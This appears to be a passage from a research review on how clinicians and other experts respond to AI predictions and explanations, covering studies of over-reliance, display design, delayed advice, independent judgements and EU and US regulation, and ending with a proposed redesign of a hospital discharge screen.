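An average gain, such as the radiologists' 12.2 points, can hide doctors who did worse with the same help. Seniority makes some difference, as senior doctors gave less weight than residents did to a model's unexplained advice on blood products. But clinicians in the same job can also respond very differently to the same explanation.

### Ten clinicians, ten responses

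Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. The clinicians worked alone at first, then with a model's estimates, and finally with explanations as well. The stages were at least a day apart. The explanations matched parts of each image with similar-looking parts of images from fetuses of known age.

The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimates and to 14.3 with the explanations, though the second fall was not statistically significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so most clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates.

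Six clinicians had smaller errors with explanations than with estimates alone, and four had larger ones. These are the results for five of the ten, where agreement is the share of a clinician's estimates that fell within the model's two-week range:

| | Agreement, estimates only | Agreement, with explanations | Change in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A | 49% | 98% | −7.1 days |
| Clinician B | 29% | 37% | −7.1 days |
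| Clinician C | 100% | 100% | −1.1 days |
| Clinician D | 100% | 100% | +0.4 days |
| Clinician E | 97% | 69% | +4.4 days |

Clinician A said seeing which area the model used improved their trust and understanding. Clinician E said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and stopped looking at its estimates, which was a disadvantage because the model was accurate.

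Clinicians C and D agreed with the model on every image in both stages, but their errors changed by up to 1.1 days. A change of about a day therefore doesn't show that explanations affected a clinician's reliance on the model. For four of the ten clinicians, errors changed by 1.2 days or less. Of the other six, whose changes were clearer, four improved and two got worse.

Nicolson and colleagues found that nothing known about the clinicians beforehand, including age, experience and opinions about AI, predicted who would benefit. Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to improve (a correlation of −0.74 with the change in error). With only ten participants, however, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of experience. Nicolson and colleagues also cite research by Yu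 and colleagues in which predictions without explanations helped some clinicians more than others, with no clear predictor of who would benefit more.

These clinicians were experts in ultrasound but not in judging age by eye. Sonographers are not trained to do this, and normally measure the head and compare the result with a growth chart. None of the clinicians had used heat maps to analyse images before.

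Specialists also differ from one another on more familiar work. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with a model's predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations as well. When explanations were added, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Some of these changes would have happened by chance even if the explanations had no effect, so the explanations did not necessarily harm all 20.

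In *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation* (2024), 35 neurosurgeons used brain scans to grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour. With the model's predictions but no explanations, they reached 87.7% accuracy. Adding explanations raised this by less than one percentage point. The model's own accuracy was 88.0%, so agreeing with it more often would have helped them little. Explanations could have raised their accuracy much further only by helping them notice the model's mistakes.

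### Physicians, students and lay people

People who know less about a task have more to gain from help with it. Nicolson and colleagues cite an X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues in which specialists in the task did not improve significantly, while other physicians could benefit from explanations. People who know less may also be less able to tell when the help is wrong.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested both possibilities. They first asked 623 lay people to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The model was right about ten of them and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and its confidence, and some also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by a language model. This is how the lay participants' accuracy changed, in percentage points:

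| | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Each kind of explanation made lay people follow the model more, whether it was right or wrong. Written explanations still gave the largest overall gain (7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone), because the model was right five times out of six. If people reacted the same way to a worse model, written explanations would lose this advantage once the model was right less than about 58% of the time.

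In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the much harder task of naming the disease in each photograph from hundreds of possibilities. Their accuracy rose by 21.5 points with the model's help, and changed by about two points at most when the model's prediction was wrong. They gained most from the prediction alone and least from the written explanation, but this difference was not statistically significant.

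Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted the model's errors. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that Xu's explanation is that clinicians check the model against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people use the model's explanation to form an opinion.

But the physicians' unaided accuracy was only 11.5%, compared with 69.7% for the lay people, so they had few correct answers that the model's bad advice could change. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the model's different wrong diagnosis would also show no loss of accuracy. The results therefore don't establish that the physicians rejected bad advice.

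A fairer comparison comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they correctly diagnosed only cases that the model also got right. After adjustment for other differences, including expertise in skin disease, the share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points higher among students than among physicians. But a student who rejects the model's wrong diagnosis and gives a different wrong one also counts as deferential, so part of the gap may reflect the students' lack of knowledge.

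With written explanations, physicians' confidence was a better guide to whether they were right (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without the model). A doctor who knows which of their diagnoses may be wrong can refer those patients to a dermatologist, even if the explanation hasn't improved the diagnosis. Among lay people, written explanations made confidence a worse guide when the model was wrong.

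### Seniors who check and juniors who don't

How people use a screen gives some idea of whether they are checking a prediction or accepting it. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested a program that predicts whether a dialysis patient will die within a year, or whether a woman expecting more than one baby will give birth early. The screen shows how the risk changed between visits, which inputs mattered most, and a summary written by a language model. Sixteen people, from medical students to chief physicians, each assessed five patients with the program and five from the records alone.

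In screen recordings of nine senior and three junior clinicians, seniors inspected individual points on the risk curve an average of 2.1 times, compared with 0.6 for juniors, and moved between past trends and current values 1.7 times, compared with 0.4. Seniors took longer per patient with the program than without it (132 seconds compared with 114), while juniors were faster (75 compared with 111), but neither change was statistically significant. Zhu and colleagues interpret these differences as seniors testing the program's reasoning and juniors relying on its summary to organise their own.

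The accuracy results are unreliable, though they fit that explanation. With the program, seniors improved from 56% to 80% and juniors fell from 73% to 60%. Neither change was statistically significant, and the comparison included only five seniors and three juniors, all from one hospital's kidney department. Each participant assessed five patients per condition, so the juniors went from 11 right answers out of 15 to nine.

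The "junior" label is also doubtful. Zhu and colleagues define juniors as having at most five years of experience, but only one of the eight people from that department fits. The other two "juniors" seem to be nurses with more than ten years' experience. If so, the study compared senior physicians with two nurses and a resident, and the results could reflect differences in job as well as experience.

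### Dangerous advice in intensive care

Mouse movements show only what people do on the screen. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) fitted 19 intensive-care physicians with glasses that recorded where they looked. In a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart, each physician examined a patient with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A large display then showed invented dose recommendations, some deliberately dangerous, with four explanations, and the physician could change the prescription.

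The physicians looked at the display more often when the advice was unsafe (an average of 962 fixations, compared with 704). Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference too small for a study of this size to distinguish from chance. The physicians seem to have noticed the problem by looking at the dose.

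The physicians' final doses of the blood-pressure drug were much further from unsafe advice than from safe advice (0.30 compared with 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute). For fluid, the distances were similar, averaging 155 and 171 millilitres per hour. This doesn't prove that the physicians accepted dangerous advice about fluid, because their prescriptions already differed widely before they saw any recommendation.

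The explanations could not have helped physicians tell safe advice from unsafe advice, though, because Nagendran and colleagues showed the same explanations with both for each patient. The physicians still rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, and their ratings of each type did not match how much they looked at it.

An extreme dose is also the easiest mistake for an intensive-care physician to catch. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that physicians might respond differently to borderline advice, which could make them uneasy without being obviously dangerous.

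### Sources that seem to agree

Plausible mistakes are harder to catch, especially when they come with references. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026) built a program that answers questions about skin disease by searching guidelines and a textbook, and cites the passages it used. They tested it with 46 physicians working in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the program's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and could change their own answer.

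Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Only one physician did worse with the program, 37 did better and eight stayed the same. But the physicians' response to a disagreement depended heavily on whether they thought at least one source supported the program's answer:

| | A source seemed to support it | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, program right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
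| Physician right, program wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When the program was wrong, the physicians almost always kept their correct answer if its sources seemed irrelevant, but gave it up in 15 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support the wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians did not reliably notice when a passage was about the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence needed to settle the question.

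Still, trusting the sources was sensible in this study. In the disagreements where a source seemed supportive and one side was right, the program was right 121 times and the physician 23 times. The physicians ended up with 101 right answers in these cases, 20 fewer than if they had always followed the program. Even without a supportive source, always following it would have given 50 right answers instead of 40. Compared with an ideal decision-maker who knows these rates, the physicians followed the program too little overall, although they followed it too often when it was wrong.

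This calculation counts every mistake as equally bad. A hospital may worry more about a program that leads a doctor to abandon the right treatment than about one that fails to correct a doctor who was already wrong.

The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not control which answers had convincing sources. The physicians judged the sources after seeing the program's answer, so those who already found the answer persuasive may have rated its sources more highly. To learn whether citations cause the problem, researchers would have to attach good, irrelevant and missing sources to both right and wrong answers.

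### Experts in machine learning

Earlier research by Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists misread interpretability tools, which suggests that knowing how models work may not protect people from misreading an explanation. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists, grouped mainly by their scores on a test of AI knowledge. Each participant used a SHAP tutorial and a set of SHAP charts to study a model that predicted which passengers survived the sinking of the Titanic. The subject needed no specialist knowledge, so domain expertise played little part.

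Novices built their understanding around the charts and often treated them as the truth about the model. They sometimes misread the charts. One recalled a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive, when women survived far more often.

Experts began with the data and their own hypotheses and used SHAP only to check them. They asked how the software calculated its values and often ran their own analyses instead. Some of this caution was reasonable, but several experts blamed SHAP for faults that came from the data or the model, and only two correctly told these apart. Another expert was unsure whether a SHAP value of −0.86 was a slope, when it is actually a contribution to the model's prediction.

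On ten questions about the model, novices averaged 80.9% and experts 74.2%. The difference is less than one question, and with groups this small it could be chance. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the gap to working style more than ability. They say novices inspected the charts thoroughly and so remembered them better, while experts skimmed selectively. Both groups were about equally confident.

All the participants were between 21 and 30, so even the experts were fairly early in their careers. The study also can't show who would make better decisions with a real model. A novice who trusts the charts will do well if the model is sound, but a sceptical expert is more likely to discover when it isn't, provided they look for the fault in the right place.

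### What protects an expert from bad advice

Long experience helps most when it gives a person another way to reach the answer. Allegheny's child-welfare workers could compare a faulty score with the family's records and the details of the call. Intensive-care physicians know roughly what dose of a blood-pressure drug a patient needs. A sonographer who has never judged a fetus's age by eye has much less to check a model's estimate against, as does a family doctor who sees one photograph of an unfamiliar rash. Clinicians like these two usually do better to follow an accurate model, even though they will also follow its mistakes.

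Experts can catch bad advice only if it looks wrong to them. The clinicians in the pneumonia experiment had little reason to doubt a prediction of pneumonia in an 80-year-old. A readmission model that overstated elderly patients' risk could mislead an experienced doctor in the same way. The doctor would be much more likely to object if the model gave a healthy 25-year-old a 60% risk.

A supporting source or a fluent explanation can make a plausible mistake harder to reject, as it did for many of Chanda and colleagues' dermatology physicians. Timing also mattered in Xu and colleagues' experiment, where the share of physicians who deferred to the model was 19 percentage points higher when they saw its diagnosis and a written explanation before giving their own answer. Final accuracy was about the same whether physicians saw the advice first or answered first, but the model was right in most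 cases, so the extra mistakes would barely change the average.

Job titles and years of service are weak guides to who can safely overrule a model. A senior cardiologist may be excellent at predicting which patients will be readmitted with heart failure but no better than a resident at predicting which will be readmitted after a fall. A hospital could learn more by comparing each doctor's own predictions with the model's for the same kinds of patient.

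## How should a prediction be presented to an expert who must decide?

A hospital that knows which of its doctors predict well for which patients must still decide how to present a model's predictions to them. It can choose how to label the inputs, what the doctor can check, whether the prediction appears before or after the doctor makes their own judgement, and how to warn the doctor about where the model predicts poorly.

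### Inputs in the expert's own words

Even a readable model can confuse people if its inputs look like code. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 child-welfare screeners in a Colorado county that was introducing a risk score from 1 to 20. The score came from a LASSO regression, a weighted sum whose training sets many weights to zero. It had 461 inputs and predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years.

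The screeners who tried the bare score on past cases tended to ignore it when they disagreed with it. One team said it didn't know enough about what the score meant to use it properly. The researchers then built several displays and tested them with 12 data or social scientists and 13 of the screeners. The screeners found a list of each input's contribution helpful in 92% of their case analyses, a summary of past cases with the same score in 21%, a tool for changing the inputs in 16%, and a general ranking of the inputs in none.

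Participants still had trouble reading the list of contributions, so the researchers changed it:

- It showed more than 400 inputs, many with no weight. The new version shows the ten largest contributions unless the user asks for more.
- It gave a child's age both as a number and as a set of age bands, and one could have a large contribution while the other had none. The new version combines them in one row and adds up their contributions.
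- It used entries such as "child has siblings: false". The new version says "child does not have siblings".

The researchers also called contributions "risk factors" and "protective factors", the terms screeners already used when they discussed a case. They avoided "positive" and "negative" because a positive contribution raises the risk score, which is bad for the child.

Better wording can't fix a model that uses data in an odd way. One participant saw that missing birth dates for two parents had lowered the score and couldn't imagine how that was protective. The display may have described the model accurately. Hiding that row would make the explanation more comfortable but less faithful to the model, so the agency should ask the developers why the model treats missing dates this way.

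These changes are easy to make and address problems that users had. But the study used artificial family data and measured opinions, so it can't show whether screeners made better decisions. The scientists reported using the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46% of cases, compared with 16% for the screeners, which is a reason not to use non-experts in place of experts when testing reliance.

### Normal ranges and trends

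Clinicians often need to know whether a value is unusual and whether it is changing. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist in Germany and showed them a prototype that uses seven blood values to predict whether a patient's heart failure is about to worsen suddenly.

Twelve of the 15 ranked a SHAP bar chart above a table of counterfactuals and a short rule. They also wanted to see normal ranges, recent trends and changes from the patient's starting value. One cardiologist said that a risk of 83% meant little on its own, but that a tenfold increase would be a reason to call the patient immediately.

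Six participants misread the counterfactuals as measurements taken over time. Others worried about how a colleague might act on them. One scenario lowered the risk by raising haemoglobin, which could prompt an unnecessary transfusion. Another included a sodium level that a cardiologist called incompatible with life.

Adding trends has a less obvious drawback. The prototype's model learned from individual blood tests, so it couldn't take a trend into account, but a doctor who saw a steep rise plotted next to the risk might assume the model had already allowed for it. In Correll and colleagues' study, lay participants became more trusting when they saw accurate charts that had nothing to do with how the model worked. A designer can avoid this by putting such information in a separate panel labelled "not used by the model".

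Haas and colleagues suggest showing the bar chart by default and keeping the counterfactuals one click away. This fits what the clinicians said they wanted, but each saw explanations for only one patient and made no treatment decisions.

### Making predictions cheap to check

When a model is far more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy. Many of the experiments that seem to show that explanations improve decisions had such a gap. In one, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 51% accuracy, the model reached 87%, and people with the model's help reached 75%.

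In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 crowd workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's prediction and confidence reached 89%, and people who also saw the most influential words highlighted reached 88%.

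Adding explanations was not significantly better than showing the model's confidence alone in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer helped people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Explanations written by experts did no better overall. Highlighting evidence for the other answer whenever the model was unsure made people agree with the model less often in those cases, but didn't clearly improve their accuracy, because someone who doubts the model still has to find the right answer.

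The effort of checking a prediction may explain these results. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh this effort against the ease of accepting the prediction. If checking the explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, many won't check it. Explanations should therefore reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

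In one study, 731 laypeople had to choose the correct exit from a maze with the help of a simulated AI. In the first experiment, with 340 people, the AI was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a line drawn through the maze, and when its answer was wrong, the line went through a wall. Explanations made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones. In later experiments, over-reliance also fell when the explanation was easier to follow and when people earned more for a correct answer.

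A SHAP chart can't prove a prediction wrong the way a line through a wall proves a maze solution wrong. A doctor can read that earlier admissions added 27 percentage points and still not know whether 60% is right. The inputs are easier to check. If the screen shows when staff recorded that the patient lives alone and links to the entry, the doctor can find out in seconds whether this is still true. The maze experiments suggest that such links could help, but they didn't test them.

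Similar past cases might also help people notice errors, especially if the screen shows where the model got them wrong. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people, most of them experienced in machine learning, to think aloud while they predicted incomes and classified biographies. Showing two similar cases, each with the model's prediction and the true answer, reduced over-reliance, while feature attributions increased it. Participants overrode the model when they had a strong opinion of their own, when the explanation relied on inputs they thought were poor evidence, or when they suspected the model couldn't handle the case.

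This evidence only weakly supports showing past cases to experts. In the experiment on explanation styles discussed earlier, examples made people worse at resisting wrong advice. Zytek and colleagues' screeners didn't want to see similar families while deciding, because they feared it would encourage bias and self-fulfilling prophecies.

### Making people think before they see the advice

Designers can also delay the prediction. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 crowd workers to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a photographed meal and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

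| | Advice at once | Delayed or on request | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |

The three delaying designs reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, participants who used them still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that participants also used the AI's correct suggestions slightly less. Participants rated the delaying designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but those differences could be due to chance.

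People who enjoy effortful thinking seemed to benefit more. When the AI was wrong, the share of them who found both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which wasn't statistically significant. But both groups improved by similar amounts when judged only on finding the right ingredient.

The experiment found no clear difference between the three delays. Asking for the doctor's judgement first also gives a hospital a record it can later compare with the model's predictions and the outcomes. But asking first takes time for every patient, including those for whom the prediction would not have changed the decision.

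### Combining independent judgements

A hospital could also use a model without showing its advice to the doctor. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a procedure in which a person and a model judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, another person decides without seeing the model's advice.

Suppose each person is right with probability p and the model with probability m, and their mistakes are independent. The procedure's accuracy is then

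p × m + p² × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × m × p

When a doctor and a model disagree, a second doctor can break the tie. If doctors are right 75% of the time, the model is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the final decision is right for about 86% of patients. The first doctor and the model are both right for 60% of patients. For another 11%, only the first doctor is right and the second doctor agrees, and for 15%, only the model is right and the second doctor agrees with it. The second doctor is needed for 35% of patients.

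In Berger and colleagues' data, when people disagreed with the model, they accepted its advice on average 34% of the time if it was right and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. A doctor who saw the model's advice and reacted the same way would be right about 79% of the time, slightly less often than the model alone.

Berger and colleagues compared the two approaches on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Four of the datasets were medical, with 150 people judging skin lesions or colonoscopies. Most of the other participants were laypeople recruited online. Independent judgements did better on all ten datasets, by an average of 4.5 percentage points. When the model's advice came with explanations, independent judgements did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, including one with dermatologists, where the gain was three points.

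Some of that gain may come from the extra person. A tiebreaker was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, so a fairer test would also give the advised doctor a colleague to consult. Berger and colleagues suggest using the best and busiest experts only as tiebreakers, which would limit the demands on their time.

When the model was wrong, the method's final answer was right about 12 percentage points less often than when people saw the advice, partly because people and models tend to make the same mistakes. The method was still more accurate overall because the models were right 77% of the time. If a model's errors fall mainly on one group of patients, the method could make decisions worse for that group while improving them for everyone else. The results come from recombining decisions that people had already made, so a hospital would need a live trial before relying on them.

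### Warning when the model is out of its depth

A predicted risk of 60% expresses uncertainty about whether the patient will return, but it doesn't show how much the model has learned about similar patients. Confidence scores may help with some predictions, and a few participants in Bansal and colleagues' study accepted the AI's answer only when its confidence was above a threshold such as 85%. But a confidence score can't reveal mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

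Training users on a model's limits may not help much either. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 laypeople in the UK to rate an AI's predictions about 15 skin lesions. Every prediction came with a melanoma score, a map of the image areas that influenced it and a "reliability score" that was low when the image was unlike the training data. Beforehand, some participants saw example predictions that were confident, uncertain or a mix of both, while others saw none. One group also learned that rotating or blurring a photograph could change the prediction.

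That last warning had an inconsistent effect on ratings of individual predictions and no clear effect on trust in the system as a whole. Participants' ratings didn't come closer to the system's actual performance over the 15 cases, which isn't surprising, since nobody told them which predictions were right. The study can't show whether the reliability score helped, because all participants saw it. Participants also made no medical decisions.

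A reliability score also gives the reader a second number to reconcile with the prediction. In one of the cases, the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 but the reliability score was only 11. Replacing the prediction with a message that the case is too unlike the training data may be clearer, but doctors would then lose some useful estimates.

Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy skepticism in AI*, argue that designers of explanations wrongly assume that users want to investigate a model. They describe clinicians who trusted a model's predictions unconditionally, although its developers knew that some predictions were wrong. The developers had included a gallery of similar patients to show how the model worked. The clinicians who helped build the system liked the gallery, but later users ignored it. They compare the model to spam filters, which most people use without wanting to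 know how they work. They base their argument on their own experience, not on an experiment.

A short warning that appears only when it applies would suit these experts better than a panel they have to open. Such a warning helped lay participants in a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues.

When the model performs badly for a group of patients, the warning should include counts and how certain the difference is. It could read, "The model missed 15 of 50 readmissions among dialysis patients and 200 of 1,000 among others. This difference could be due to chance." A hospital also has to keep such warnings rare, because doctors who see one for every patient will probably stop reading them.

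### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13, on transparency, requires developers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups.

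Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

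In the US, decision support software can be exempt from the Food and Drug Administration's device rules if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, even if it explains its output with clear heat maps. In its 2026 guidance, the agency also says it doesn't intend to enforce device rules on software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

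Both sets of rules rely more on human reviewers than the evidence supports. A developer can tell clinicians about automation bias and give them a button to override the model, but neither ensures that they will notice a wrong prediction. In Jabbour's experiment, clinicians who saw heat maps were still less accurate with a biased model than without one. The FDA's condition also concerns whether clinicians can review the reasons, but Vasconcelos and colleagues' results suggest that many people won't do so if it takes too much effort.

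Approval rules also make it hard to collect better evidence. Haas and colleagues point out that a hospital generally can't test a system in live care until regulators have approved it, but developers have to demonstrate transparency to get that approval. Tests with realistic past cases can provide some of the missing evidence.

Bjelogrlic and colleagues criticise the Act and similar frameworks for letting regulators and technical experts decide what transparency means. Their Geneva panel gave human review the highest priority and wanted more transparency from systems that recommend treatment than from those that only provide information. These preferences are reasonable, but human review protects patients only if the reviewer can catch the model's mistakes.

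### Redesigning a discharge screen

Suppose a hospital's readmission model has 100 inputs and gives the patient from the earlier examples a 60% risk. Two earlier admissions, living alone and being 80 still account for nearly all of the difference from the average patient's 20%. The old screen shows everything the software can produce. The new one could look like this:

| Old screen | New screen | Reason |
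|---|---|---|
| The risk appears as soon as the doctor opens the record | The doctor first records whether a readmission is likely | In Buçinca and colleagues' lay experiment, delaying advice reduced over-reliance |
| "0.5987: HIGH" in red | "Of 100 patients with this estimate, about 60 return within 30 days and 40 don't. Average: 20" | The label hides how many high-risk patients stay well, and the decimals suggest too much precision |
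| "Consider delaying discharge" | "Review follow-up arrangements" | The risk doesn't show whether a longer stay would help |
| 100 rows, such as "LIVES_WITH_OTHERS = FALSE" | "Two earlier admissions +27, lives alone +6, aged 80 +6, everything else +1" | Zytek and colleagues' participants struggled with long lists and coded inputs; the last item keeps the total correct |
| Values without context | "Average patient: 0.5 admissions, aged 70; 40% live alone" | Haas and colleagues' clinicians wanted reference values, and these also show the comparison group |
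| No sources | The date of each entry and a link to it | Outdated or mistaken entries become easier to find |
| "Risk falls below 50% if age is 66" | Removed | The patient can't act on it, and clinicians misread similar tables |
| Blood-pressure chart beside the risk | Separate panel labelled "not used by the model" | Readers might think the model had considered the trend |
| "AI can make mistakes" on every record | A specific warning, only for patients it concerns | A constant warning can't tell a doctor which predictions to doubt |

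The dates could matter for this patient. If staff recorded in March that he lives alone, and his daughter has since moved in, the doctor can correct the outdated entry. His estimated risk would then fall to about 47.5%, as in the earlier counterfactual.

Much of the evidence behind these changes comes from laypeople or from experts' opinions, and none of these studies tested all the changes together. Before adopting the new screen, the hospital could give doctors a set of past cases, including some with outdated entries and some that the model got wrong. Half the doctors would use the old screen and half the new one. The hospital could then compare how many of the model's mistakes each group caught, how much good advice it rejected and how long it took.
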